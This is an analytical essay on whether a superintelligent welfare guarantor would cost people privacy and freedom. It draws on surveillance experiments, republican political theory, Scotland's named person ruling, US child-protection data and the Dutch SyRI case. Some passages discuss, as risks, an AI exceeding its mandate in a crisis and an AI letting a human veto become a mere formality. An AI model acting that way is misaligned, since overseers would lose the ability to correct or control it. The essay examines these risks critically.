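Imagine three machines, each of which sees and understands everything that a woman called Marta does at home. One never tells anybody and never acts. Another forgets each thing as soon as it has processed it. The last acts only if she falls below the floor. Whether Marta loses privacy depends on the test:

| She loses privacy if | Never tells or acts | Forgets at once | Acts only below the floor |
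|---|---|---|---|
| she loses control of the information | Yes | Yes, while it watches | Yes |
| an observer who understands takes it in | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| a conscious observer takes it in | Only if the machine is conscious | Only if the machine is conscious | Yes, if a rescue reveals it to people |
| an observer forms reliable beliefs about her | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes, and it may act on them |
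| the flow breaks the norms of its setting | Probably | Possibly | Depends on what people expect of a rescuer |

A machine that never reports or acts on what it sees is a mechanical version of what the philosopher Tony Doyle called the "perfect voyeur", someone who secretly watches another person and never uses what he learns. Elliott and Soifer think the voyeur violates his victim's privacy even though he does her no other harm. If they are right, the machine's watching can't be defended on the grounds that it is harmless, and the only defense left is that the machine lacks the kind of mind needed to violate someone's privacy.

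Forgetting doesn't undo the loss of privacy, since a stranger who reads a diary and forgets it has still read it. But it removes a large risk, because nobody can later steal the records or force the guarantor to hand them over. However, a machine that forgets at once can't notice that Marta is eating slightly less every week. It could keep only a running score of how she is doing, but that score may be what she most wants to hide.

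A guarantee needs the machine that acts only when someone is below the floor. To find out that Marta is above it, this machine has to watch her as closely as the silent one does. When it acts, other people may learn something too, because neighbours who see a rescuer at her door will guess that something is wrong. A third of the alarms in the invented world were false, so many neighbours would guess this about people who were fine.

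If everyone knows that the guarantor never misses a shortfall, Marta's employer can infer even from its inaction that she is above the guaranteed minimum. Technical limits on what a machine inspector reports could reduce what humans learn, but they don't change what it takes in.

### How people behave when a machine watches

Surveillance by a machine could change how people live even if it took nobody's privacy on any of these tests. In four experiments, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University compared reactions to algorithms and to human watchers (*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, 2024).

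Researchers first asked 107 Americans to recall one time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their autonomy at 2.8 under the AI and 3.3 under the person. They also wanted to resist the AI more than the person (3.5 versus 2.9).

Two further experiments measured what people did. Groups of students on Zoom thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an account labelled "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes, the watcher told them they weren't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions.

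| Experiment | Measure | AI watcher | Human watcher |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 157 students | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 157 students | Ideas per student | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 117 students | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 117 students | Ideas per student | 6.2 | 7.7 |

The smaller experiment was more careful because both watchers stayed in the meeting throughout and sent their message in writing, so the human lost the advantage of turning up and speaking. Students again felt less autonomy under the AI than under the human (3.9 against 4.6). Their lower sense of autonomy was consistent with the extra criticism, but it didn't explain why they had fewer ideas.

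In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they rated their autonomy at 2.5 under the algorithm and 2.9 under the person. When the purpose was to give them feedback to help them develop, the ratings rose to 3.2 and 3.0, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Participants were also less inclined to quit when the monitoring was meant to help them.

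This is encouraging for a guarantor, which would presumably present its watching as help. But 3.2 is still below the middle of the scale. A guarantor also has to evaluate people, since it decides who is below the floor, and a father it suspects of neglect won't see being watched as feedback.

None of the four experiments included an unwatched group, so they compare algorithms with human watchers but don't measure the effect of being watched at all. Schlund and Zitek attribute their results partly to a common belief that algorithms can't take context into account. People might drop that belief about a superintelligence that obviously understood them, and so resist it less. On the access account, that machine would take more of their privacy even though they objected to it less.

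In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's disclosures of NSA surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by nearly 30%. Reading these articles was legal, and very few readers could have expected an analyst to look at their records. But the NSA employs people, and readers had reason to fear them. The study can't show what readers would have done had they been sure no human would ever look.

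Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, argues that people react to machines with faces or voices as though they were human, and feel observed around them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by asking questions based on the user's last answer, and was disturbed by how readily people treated it as a person. Calo worries that social machines in bedrooms, bathrooms and cars could leave people with almost no solitude, even if the machines record nothing.

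Even if a guarantor stayed out of sight, people would know it existed. In Jeremy Bentham's prison design, which Macnish discusses, inmates can never tell whether the warder is looking, so they behave as if he always is.

### Inference without new sensors

Keeping the guarantor's cameras and microphones out of people's homes may not limit what it can learn about them. In Kerr's example, nobody told a shop that a customer was pregnant, but the shop inferred it from purchases that were not secret.

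Language models can make similar inferences from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had several models infer personal details such as age, income and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of the details right with its first guess. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Weak clues quickly add up. Suppose that 2% of people are below the floor, so the odds that Marta is one of them are 1 to 49. The guarantor notices $k$ signs, each of which is three times as common among people below the floor as among everyone else. She answers messages late, cancels plans, buys less food, is online at four in the morning and has stopped making jokes. If the signs are independent, the odds become

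$$\frac{1}{49} \times 3^k.$$

With all five signs, the odds are about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If a law kept her food purchases from the guarantor, the probability would still be 62%. If the law also withheld the record of her sleepless nights, it would be 36%, or 18 times the average. Real signs overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a superintelligence would have thousands of signs to choose from. Some would come from her friends' messages, whether or not she had enrolled.

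If a judgment that someone is depressed has an 83% chance of being right, it will be wrong for about one person in six. On Kerr's account, a false belief that Marta is depressed does not reduce her privacy, because there is no such fact to know. She may still be upset when a stranger comes to ask about it.

If ordinary records reveal so much, privacy depends on the AI not drawing inferences from them. Kerr proposes a "presumption of ignorance", analogous to the presumption of innocence, to limit which beliefs others may form about people. Tactful humans do something similar when they choose not to wonder why a colleague has been crying. It is harder to say what this would mean for an AI, because a system that predicts well what Marta will write next may already have inferred that she is depressed, even if nobody asked it to. Marta also couldn't easily check whether it had refrained from drawing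 a conclusion.

The guarantor also has to make the inferences its promise requires. It might agree never to work out Marta's politics, her religion or whom she is sleeping with. But to tell depression from grief, it has to find out whether somebody has died, and to tell either from heartbreak, it has to know about her love life. Only a guarantor that promised something narrower, such as money, could avoid nearly all of these inferences.

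## Whether a kind protector's power makes people unfree

Even a guarantor that learned very little about people would need the power to step in when they were in trouble, though it might rarely use it. Whether that power would make people less free even when unused depends on what liberty is, and philosophers have given two main answers.

### Two ideas of liberty

One view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty and associated it with Thomas Hobbes, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. On this view, a guarantor takes liberty only from the people it stops or overrides. The guarantor in the invented world of 8 billion people would have interfered far less than ordinary governments do. It raised about 230 million alarms, true and false, so 97% of people would never have heard from it, and most of the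 others would have received an offer of help that they could turn down.

If liberty means non-domination, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. The guarantor's standing power is then itself a loss of liberty for all 8 billion people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the appeal of this idea with the example of a well-meaning master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If liberty were non-interference, these slaves would be largely free, and a slave would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods. Likewise, a colony whose rulers barely governed it would lose freedom by winning independence if its own parliament then passed more laws. Many people find these conclusions absurd.

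Philosophers who hold this view call themselves republicans, after a tradition of political thought that goes back to Rome. Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop it, gave three conditions for domination in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In 1996 he had written that the powerful party can interfere "with impunity and at will", and *Digital Domination* (2025) applies that wording to AI. On this view, a master dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them, while a tax inspector who has to follow the law and answer to a court can interfere with people without dominating them.

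For Pettit, a decision is arbitrary unless people can "more or less effectively contest" it when it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. In practice, he wants officials to give public reasons, everyone to have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body to hear the objections.

Critics reply that non-domination is only a roundabout name for secure non-interference. They ask what a slave would be missing if his master were certain never to use the whip. Pettit answers that it matters how people come to be secure, and that slaves made safer by a kind master still have a master. No evidence could settle this dispute, because both sides agree on everything that will happen to the slave.

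People who care only about actual interference still have some reason to worry about unused power, because a kind guarantor may not stay kind. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning against people. The risk is then about 1% over a century and nearly 10% over a thousand years, and if it happened, everyone would suffer at once. This counts against giving the guarantor power indefinitely, though someone who expects enormous benefits might accept the risk.

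Republicans also have a strong reason to want a welfare floor. People who can't meet their basic needs may have to submit to an exploitative employer or depend on the whims of a charity, and a wife with no money of her own may have to put up with however her husband treats her. A guarantor could free people from millions of such masters, and those people would be freer overall if its own power over them weren't arbitrary.

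### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a kind superintelligence's power would make people unfree. The paper responds to researchers who hope to make a superintelligence safe by making it care about people. Sparrow starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Even a pet that is allowed to roam the whole house can do so only as long as its owner permits it.

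Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only in their interests, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and would still dominate them. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their wishes. Sparrow thinks this is better but not enough, because a free people must also be able to check a government that fails to convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt.

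The AI might instead come with a guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would still be subject to its whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would remain free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would be a genuine agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI's idea of human interests came to differ from what people wanted.

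Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and he expects people to try to please it, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

The fact that an AI could interfere with people if it wanted to is not enough to show that it dominates them. All the residents of a town could overpower one of their neighbours tonight if they all wanted to, and if the police joined in, no law would stop them. If that were enough for domination, nobody would ever have been free. The neighbour is free because thousands of people would have to change their minds together, and many of them would resist the rest. A single AI guarantor would not need to persuade anyone else. Sparrow is therefore right about an AI that only its own goodwill restrains, but his argument leaves open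 how much freedom other restraints would restore.

### The same argument against God

In reply, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in numbered steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
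4. So they should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him: all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and therefore perfectly good. God's goodness doesn't remove his capacity to interfere, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Most believers also think that God is an agent even though he is incapable of wanting evil, which weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine with built-in limits could be an agent. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. Some people will be happy to accept this, but anyone who would like a good God to exist has to reject one of the premises.

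Luck rejects the first, at least in its unlimited form, and defends this by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

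So people should want what Luck calls optimal freedom, as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it should. Such a power would leave many wrongs alone. Luck thinks it should not stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some arbitrary power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Luck accepts that adults are not children and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold this power.

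In this reply, Luck accepts the liberal objection's main point, that people would be less free, but argues that the loss might be worth it. Whether they would lose any freedom at all depends on the third premise, that the AI could interfere arbitrarily, which Luck does not dispute. Sparrow's argument depends mainly on this premise, which is also the one that designers could address.

The two futures also leave out a third option, in which a superintelligence's only power could be to stop unprovoked attacks, under a rule that people had adopted before they became decadent. This would save the aliens just as well. The example therefore supports a power to prevent atrocities, but not a power to correct people's diets. The comparison with parents has a similar weakness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part of it being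 valuable, and laws on children's rights improved family life by reducing parents' arbitrary power.

Luck's ideal protector resembles what the political scientist Robert Dahl called a guardian, someone who rules because they know best. Dahl objected to rule by guardians partly because he thought nobody could have the knowledge and virtue it requires. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so the case against guardians would have to rest on something other than human ignorance. One candidate is the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert doesn't make someone a boss. A doctor may know much better than her patient what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

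### A power that covers only the floor

The Sysop, Goertzel's Nanny and Luck's protector all have very broad powers, but a guarantor's could be much narrower. It might act only under a published rule, and only when someone was below the welfare floor. People could appeal against its actions, and human officials could veto them.

Republicans disagree about what makes such a power arbitrary. Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, departs from the mainstream view by arguing that power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows. Pettit and many others require the people affected to control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following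 her instructions.

| What restrains the AI | Arbitrary, if known rules are enough? | Arbitrary, if those affected must be in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own kindness | Yes | Yes |
| A published rule that it follows by choice | Yes, if it could choose otherwise | Yes |
| A rule that it cannot break and nobody can change | No | Yes |
| A rule that it cannot break but its makers can change | No, if the makers also follow known rules | Yes |
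| A rule that it cannot break and everyone affected has a say in | No | No |

If the AI cannot act outside the rule, it seems wrong to call its power arbitrary. Yudkowsky's "illegal operation" error works rather like a locked door, which doesn't dominate the person it shuts out, though whoever holds the key might. The danger then comes from the people who write the rule and can change it. A company that could quietly rewrite the rule would dominate everyone the AI could reach.

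A rule that nobody could change would remove that danger, but any mistakes in it would be permanent. A rule that people can change carries the opposite risk, since Luck's decadent humans would presumably vote to repeal the ban on attacking aliens. Pettit could answer that the aliens should have a say because the ban affects them too. A long delay before any repeal took effect would also help, as it does with Andrea's key.

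A guarantor that follows a rule can still leave people unfree. A community might regulate every detail of its members' lives by published rules that never changed without a vote. Its members wouldn't suffer arbitrary power, but hardly anyone would want to live there. The level of the minimum therefore matters as much as the rule. The guarantor would rarely have grounds to act if the minimum were enough food, but it would have grounds to interfere in almost anything if the minimum were a happy life.

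A high floor also makes the rule vaguer. An official can check whether a woman's income is below a fixed sum, but deciding whether her life is going badly enough to qualify takes judgement. Such discretion does not always amount to domination, and the US Congress gives the Federal Reserve a lot of it over interest rates. Republican theorists can accept this as long as the bank has to answer for how it pursues goals the public understands, and someone outside the bank can tell whether it is doing its job.

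### Can people check a much cleverer guarantor?

Rost examines an arrangement very like the narrow guarantor. A superintelligence has authority over one defined area, and ordinary governments keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Even assuming that the AI is at least trying to do its job, the arrangement fails four of six tests because the AI is so much more capable than people. Better design might fix two of the failures, the tendency of the AI's authority to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are that people cannot follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its decisions, and Rost thinks these need new political theory.

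Legislators may not understand every model a central bank uses, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the bank's governor and appoint another. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that against a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the AI's performance for themselves. A legal right to override the AI would do little good if nobody could tell when to use it.

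This conclusion seems too pessimistic about some floors. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, and food is one of them. Hungry people know they are hungry, and a few thousand random visits by human inspectors would show whether the guarantor was keeping its promise. Protection from violence is harder to check. If the guarantor removes a man from his home because it predicts he will kill his wife, and she survives, nobody can observe what he would have done, so a correct removal looks the same as a mistaken one.

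A human veto would need surprisingly few reviewers. If the 230 million alarms in the invented world came over a year and a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each before the guarantor could act, about 21,000 full-time reviewers could do the work. But a strangling victim would die before the ten minutes were up, so in emergencies the review would have to come after the guarantor acted. In other cases, the reviewer would read a file prepared by the guarantor and would probably approve nearly everything. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that the goal of human welfare doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to keep the human veto effective, since welfare can stay high when the veto exists only in form.

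Appeals are more promising, because the person who complains knows things that the reviewer doesn't. If one in ten of the 76 million people who got a false alarm appealed, and a panel member could hear 500 cases a year, about 15,000 members would be enough. Panel members should be people, or at least machines that the guarantor doesn't control. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends that when an AI cannot explain each decision, its operators publish stable principles, send plain-language letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer an impartial review that can correct the rule as well as the outcome. Abiri is mainly concerned with whether people accept an authority as rightful, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI might not be accepted. People can also accept an authority that leaves them unfree, though, so their acceptance wouldn't show that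 they are free.

Narrow powers tend to grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen: legislatures give an AI more tasks because it does them well, the AI exceeds its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterwards, or the boundaries of its task turn out to be vague. A welfare guarantor's powers could grow even more easily, because voters can raise the guaranteed minimum. Each increase would look generous and would give the guarantor more occasions to step in. The guarantor might also help draft the proposals for these increases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the feeling of depending on others' decisions without recourse: "You are in their hands." People who had come to rely on the guarantor for food, safety and legislation would be in that position, even if they had voted for every step. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects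 AI agents to help shape the rules that govern them, so a published rule protects people only while they can still write and understand it themselves.

These limits could make a guarantor of food or money much less of a master than Sparrow fears. They do less to restrain one that prevents crimes or looks after people's state of mind, because outsiders would find it hard to tell when it had gone wrong. The limits also don't reduce how much the guarantor watches people.

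### Stopping someone who harms another

When the guarantor unlocks the house where a brother is holding his sister, it interferes with him by taking away a choice. But he never had a right to make that choice, and his power over her was itself domination. Mill defended people's freedom only so long as they did not try to deprive others of theirs. Someone who cares about non-domination can accept the interference, provided that the rule is public and the brother can challenge the decision afterwards. Police already have this kind of power in most countries.

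Acting before he has done anything is much harder to justify. He might have bought a lock and written some angry messages, but he can't prove that he would have gone no further. A rule could require the guarantor to wait until an attack began. This would leave people freer, but the guarantor would reach some victims too late.

In the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats, and nobody lacks anything. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that a murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. People who are merely violent get something milder. This visible power falls only on people who have shown that they are dangerous.

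But a drone that arrives after a murder can't save the first victim, so the Culture doesn't guarantee protection. Its power is also broader than the drones suggest. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* quotes a character who says crime is hard to get away with because everybody has a terminal, and concludes that all power remains with the Minds. The Culture has no written laws. Its citizens can call a referendum on anything, but machines usually carry out the results, and Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. He describes the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". They have about as much freedom from interference as anyone could want, but if a Mind turned against them, they would have no rule to appeal to and no way to stop it.

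### Overriding someone for their own good

A man might give all his savings to a cult, live in an unheated hut, eat too little and say that he has never been happier. His own choices would have put him below almost any welfare minimum.

The guarantor can offer him food and a warm room without reducing his freedom under either idea of liberty, as long as it lets him refuse. If it moves him by force, it interferes with him, even if it does so kindly. Berlin allowed that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them, but he objected to pretending that it isn't coercion because the person "really" wants it. Pettit describes replacing a person's own view of their interests with someone else's as domination. This charge would apply even if a superintelligence were right about what is good for the man.

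Luck's argument gives little support for using force here, because the man in the hut is harming only himself, while the aliens and the burned child are victims of somebody else. Luck says that people should accept whatever paternalism is warranted, but doesn't say how much that is.

The simplest solution is to promise that nobody will be below the floor against their will, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote of eliminating "involuntary" suffering. The guarantor would then leave the man alone if the choice was really his. But it would have to find out whether the cult had threatened him, whether he understood what he was signing and whether he was ill. It could have less power over him only by learning more about his mind, and he might well prefer the visit from a social worker to that scrutiny.

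Asking people for consent in advance avoids some of this problem. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, in which users authorise an AI to help them keep to their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. Like Andrea, a woman who has had several severe depressions could use the guarantor's power to control herself, by telling it to take her to hospital if she ever stopped eating and to ignore her protests for a week.

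Many people will never leave instructions. If one of them is unconscious, the guarantor can reasonably act first and let them object later. If the man in the hut is lucid and keeps refusing, it should leave the food at his door and go away. It would then guarantee everyone the chance to live above the floor, but some people would stay below it.

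## What happened when states watched people in order to protect them

No state has had a superintelligence to look after its citizens, but several have monitored people for their own good, and courts and researchers have recorded some of the results. The scheme closest to a universal guarantee was for children, who often can't ask for help.

### A named official for every child

In 2014 the Scottish Parliament passed the Children and Young People (Scotland) Act. Part 4 would have given every child a "named person", usually a health visitor (a nurse who visits families with young children) until the child started school and a teacher after that. The named person could advise the family, help them get services, and raise concerns about the child with other public bodies. Parents could ignore the advice but not refuse the appointment.

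Officials could already share information about a child at significant risk of harm. Ministers wanted to help earlier, and argued that nobody would have a full picture of a child's wellbeing unless officials also shared less serious concerns. The liberal objection rests on the same reasoning, that finding unreported shortfalls requires knowing everyone's condition, but the ministers saw this as a reason to share more.

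The Act listed eight indicators of wellbeing: safe, healthy, achieving, nurtured, active, respected, responsible and included. Draft guidance defined "healthy" as having "the highest attainable standards of physical and mental health", which is closer to a maximum than a minimum. A child had a "wellbeing need" if anything was harming their wellbeing or might harm it, a definition that probably covers almost every child at some point.

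Many public bodies, including the police, the ambulance service and the national sports council, would have had to pass on any information they thought was probably relevant to the named person's work and ought to be shared. Another clause would have let the authority providing the named person send information back out whenever it thought this "necessary or expedient".

### What the Supreme Court decided

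Four charities and three parents challenged the Act. They lost in two Scottish courts but won in the UK Supreme Court, where Hale, Reed and Hodge (2016) gave the leading judgment in *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate*. The main issue was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with these only if the law is clear, the aim is legitimate, and the interference goes no further than the aim justifies.

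The judges first explained what Article 8 protects. They wrote that totalitarian regimes try to get at children early and separate them from the varied influence of their families, and that a free society has to let parents raise children as they see fit, within limits. Under the scheme, offering advice or help with services would not normally interfere with Article 8 rights, they said, but sharing private information could.

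Next they asked whether the interference had a proper basis in law, and the scheme failed this test. The Act required officials to share information unless another law forbade it. The Data Protection Act restricted sharing, but made exceptions where another law required it. Because each law made an exception for the other, an official would have had great difficulty working out which one applied. The judges were even more concerned about missing safeguards. Officials could have told a range of public bodies that a girl was using contraception without her or her parents ever finding out, so the family would have had no chance to challenge the disclosure.

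The government mostly won the argument over whether the scheme went too far for its purpose. The judges called the scheme's aim "unquestionably legitimate and benign" and agreed that naming an official for every child was a rational way to pursue it. The challengers wanted named persons only where parents agreed or a child was at risk of harm. The judges replied that this would leave less scope for early help, and concluded that the appointments themselves did not breach Article 8.

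They did expect the scheme to go too far in many individual cases. The threshold for sharing confidential information was too low, and nobody had to ask for consent or tell the family afterwards. Parents might also think they had to accept the help, and officials might treat a refusal as evidence that the child was at risk.

The court therefore ruled that the information-sharing provisions were outside the Scottish Parliament's powers, and gave ministers a chance to rewrite them. This was a limited victory for opponents of monitoring, because the judges objected to secret and badly regulated sharing. A guarantor that followed clear rules and told people what information it had shared would meet much of their criticism.

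Ministers introduced a bill in 2017 to rewrite the provisions and asked an expert panel for a code of practice to go with it. According to the BBC's *Named person scheme scrapped by Scottish government*, the panel concluded that a code would be so complex that people would struggle to understand or apply it. The government withdrew the bill in September 2019, and the repeal of Part 4 took effect in May 2025. Voluntary versions of the service continued.

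The named person provisions never came into force, according to the *Children (Care and Justice) (Scotland) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), so the scheme can't show what compulsory monitoring does to families. There is slightly more evidence of benefits. The Highland council area had tried a similar approach since 2006, and in its guidance the government credits that approach with fewer children on the child protection register and fewer referrals to the official who decides whether a child needs compulsory measures. But these are the government's own claims, and other changes in Highland might explain the reductions. The Herald reported that the expert panel continued to call the named person "a progressive and humane policy", and BASW's *Repeal of Named Person Provision* describes social workers as divided, with some extremely supportive.

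### How many American families the state investigates

Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children* (2017) that child protection agencies in the United States investigate the possible maltreatment of 37.4% of children before they turn 18. Among African American children, the estimate was 53.0%.

Nobody followed those children for 18 years. The method takes the chance $h_a$ that a child whom no agency has investigated before will have a first investigation at age $a$, and chains the ages together:

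$$1 - \prod_{a=0}^{17} (1 - h_a).$$

If a child's yearly chance of a first investigation is 2.1% at every age, about 32% of children will have had one by 18. If the chance is 1.7%, the share falls to 26.6%. Small mistakes in counting first investigations can therefore change the result by several percentage points, and agencies do make them. When a clerk accidentally gives a child a second identity number, the child's second investigation looks like another child's first.

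In *Lifetime Prevalence of Child Maltreatment Reports, Substantiations, Intact Family Services*, Kim, Kim and Schneider (2026) used social security numbers to find these duplicates in Illinois. Correcting for them lowered the estimated share of children with at least one report from nearly 50% to 26.7%. They had social security numbers for only about a third of children and had to adjust the rest statistically, but a study that linked the records of everyone born in California in 1999 found nearly the same share.

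| Estimate | Investigated or reported | Maltreatment confirmed | Placed in foster care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States, 2016–2023 | 32.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Illinois, 2023 rates, duplicates removed | 26.7% | 13% | 3.6% |
| California, born 1999 | 26.3% | 10.5% | 4.3% |

The national row comes from Yi and colleagues' *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (2026), and the California row from *Cumulative Rates of Child Protection Involvement and Terminations of Parental Rights*. If the national records contain as many duplicates as those of Illinois, 32.2% is too high, and the true figure is probably between a quarter and a third. In all three rows, agencies confirm maltreatment for at most half of the children they investigate.

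The share is much lower for a single year. The latest federal report is the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, which appeared in January 2026. Agencies received about 4.4 million referrals in the year to September 2024 and took up 47% of them. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the report, gives the results for the children concerned:

| Result | Share of children |
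|---|---:|
| Agency found maltreatment | 15.8% |
| Agency did not confirm the allegation | 56.2% |
| Family got an assessment and an offer of help, with no ruling on maltreatment | 13.9% |
| Nobody had alleged anything about this child (often a sibling) | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

Counting only children about whom the agency either confirmed or failed to confirm an allegation, it found maltreatment in 22% of cases. The other 78% weren't necessarily false alarms, because small children can't describe what happened and adults lie. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a confirmed one.

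The figures also depend on where each state sets its threshold. Maine confirms maltreatment for 15.4 children in every thousand and New Jersey for 1.2, and differences in parenting are unlikely to explain the whole thirteenfold gap. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) notes that only 38 states count failing to educate a child as maltreatment.

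### Needless investigations and missed children

The evidence on whether a needless investigation harms a child is mixed. *Child protective services involvement and exclusionary school discipline* lists ways it could. Strangers ask the child intrusive questions and may examine the child's body for injuries, while the child worries about being taken away or getting a parent into trouble. But the same article cites studies that found low levels of distress, even among children who had physical examinations, particularly when investigators followed good practice. It also describes how an investigation can harm children who really are suffering. They may tell an investigator about it, hope for rescue, and find that nobody believes them or that no help comes.

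*Technology-Based Innovations in Child Maltreatment Prevention Programs*, from 2014, reports that child protection agencies confirmed maltreatment for about 1% of American children a year, while research put the true share closer to 4%. Agencies never investigated most incidents. Teachers and other school staff normally make about one referral in five, but they could no longer see the children when the pandemic closed schools in 2020. Between April and September of that year, agencies took up 23% fewer referrals than in the same months of 2019, according to Child Trends. Nobody knows how much maltreatment went unnoticed as a result.

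Deaths are the hardest cases of child maltreatment to overlook, so they should be the best evidence of whether less monitoring is dangerous, but the recent figures are disputed. Recorded deaths from maltreatment fell from 1,979 in 2023 to 1,773 in 2024. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026), written by critics of family separation, points out that deaths fell by 12% over two years while entries into foster care fell by about 6%. Marie Cohen, who writes Child Welfare Monitor, replies that the latest fall in five states was larger than the fall in the national total, and that all five have acknowledged changes or errors in how they counted. If she is right, these figures support neither side.

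A better argument for investigation is the number of families who get help. In 2024, 296,738 confirmed victims received services after an agency responded, as did 583,698 children whom the agency had not found to be victims (Child Welfare League of America [CWLA], 2026). About two thirds of the children who got services therefore came from the group that looks like wasted effort. Some of their families presumably needed a crib or a drug treatment programme and had never asked for one. But a family can receive a service without being better off for it, and some parents may have accepted because they were afraid to refuse.

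The same figures show that knowing about a shortfall often isn't enough. Agencies confirmed about 532,000 victims, but only 56% of them received any recorded service.

### Automated checks on people who receive benefits

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It was meant to protect public money rather than the people whose records it processed, so it resembles a welfare guarantor less than the Scottish scheme does, but it shows how software can examine a whole neighbourhood to find a few people. Dutch law let agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits. An intermediary replaced names with codes, and software compared the records with a risk model. Only people the model flagged had their names restored. An analyst then reviewed the results, and some of those people went into a register for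 possible investigation.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check whether the model was sound, and residents could not find out why it had flagged them. No independent body reviewed each project before it began. The government had also used SyRI only in poorer districts, and without seeing the model the judges could not rule out that it discriminated against people on low incomes or from immigrant families. They concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance, and the government did not appeal.

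The court could rule against SyRI without finding that it had wrongly accused anyone. An equally secret but flawless model would have had much the same difficulty in court, because people outside the system couldn't have known that it was flawless.

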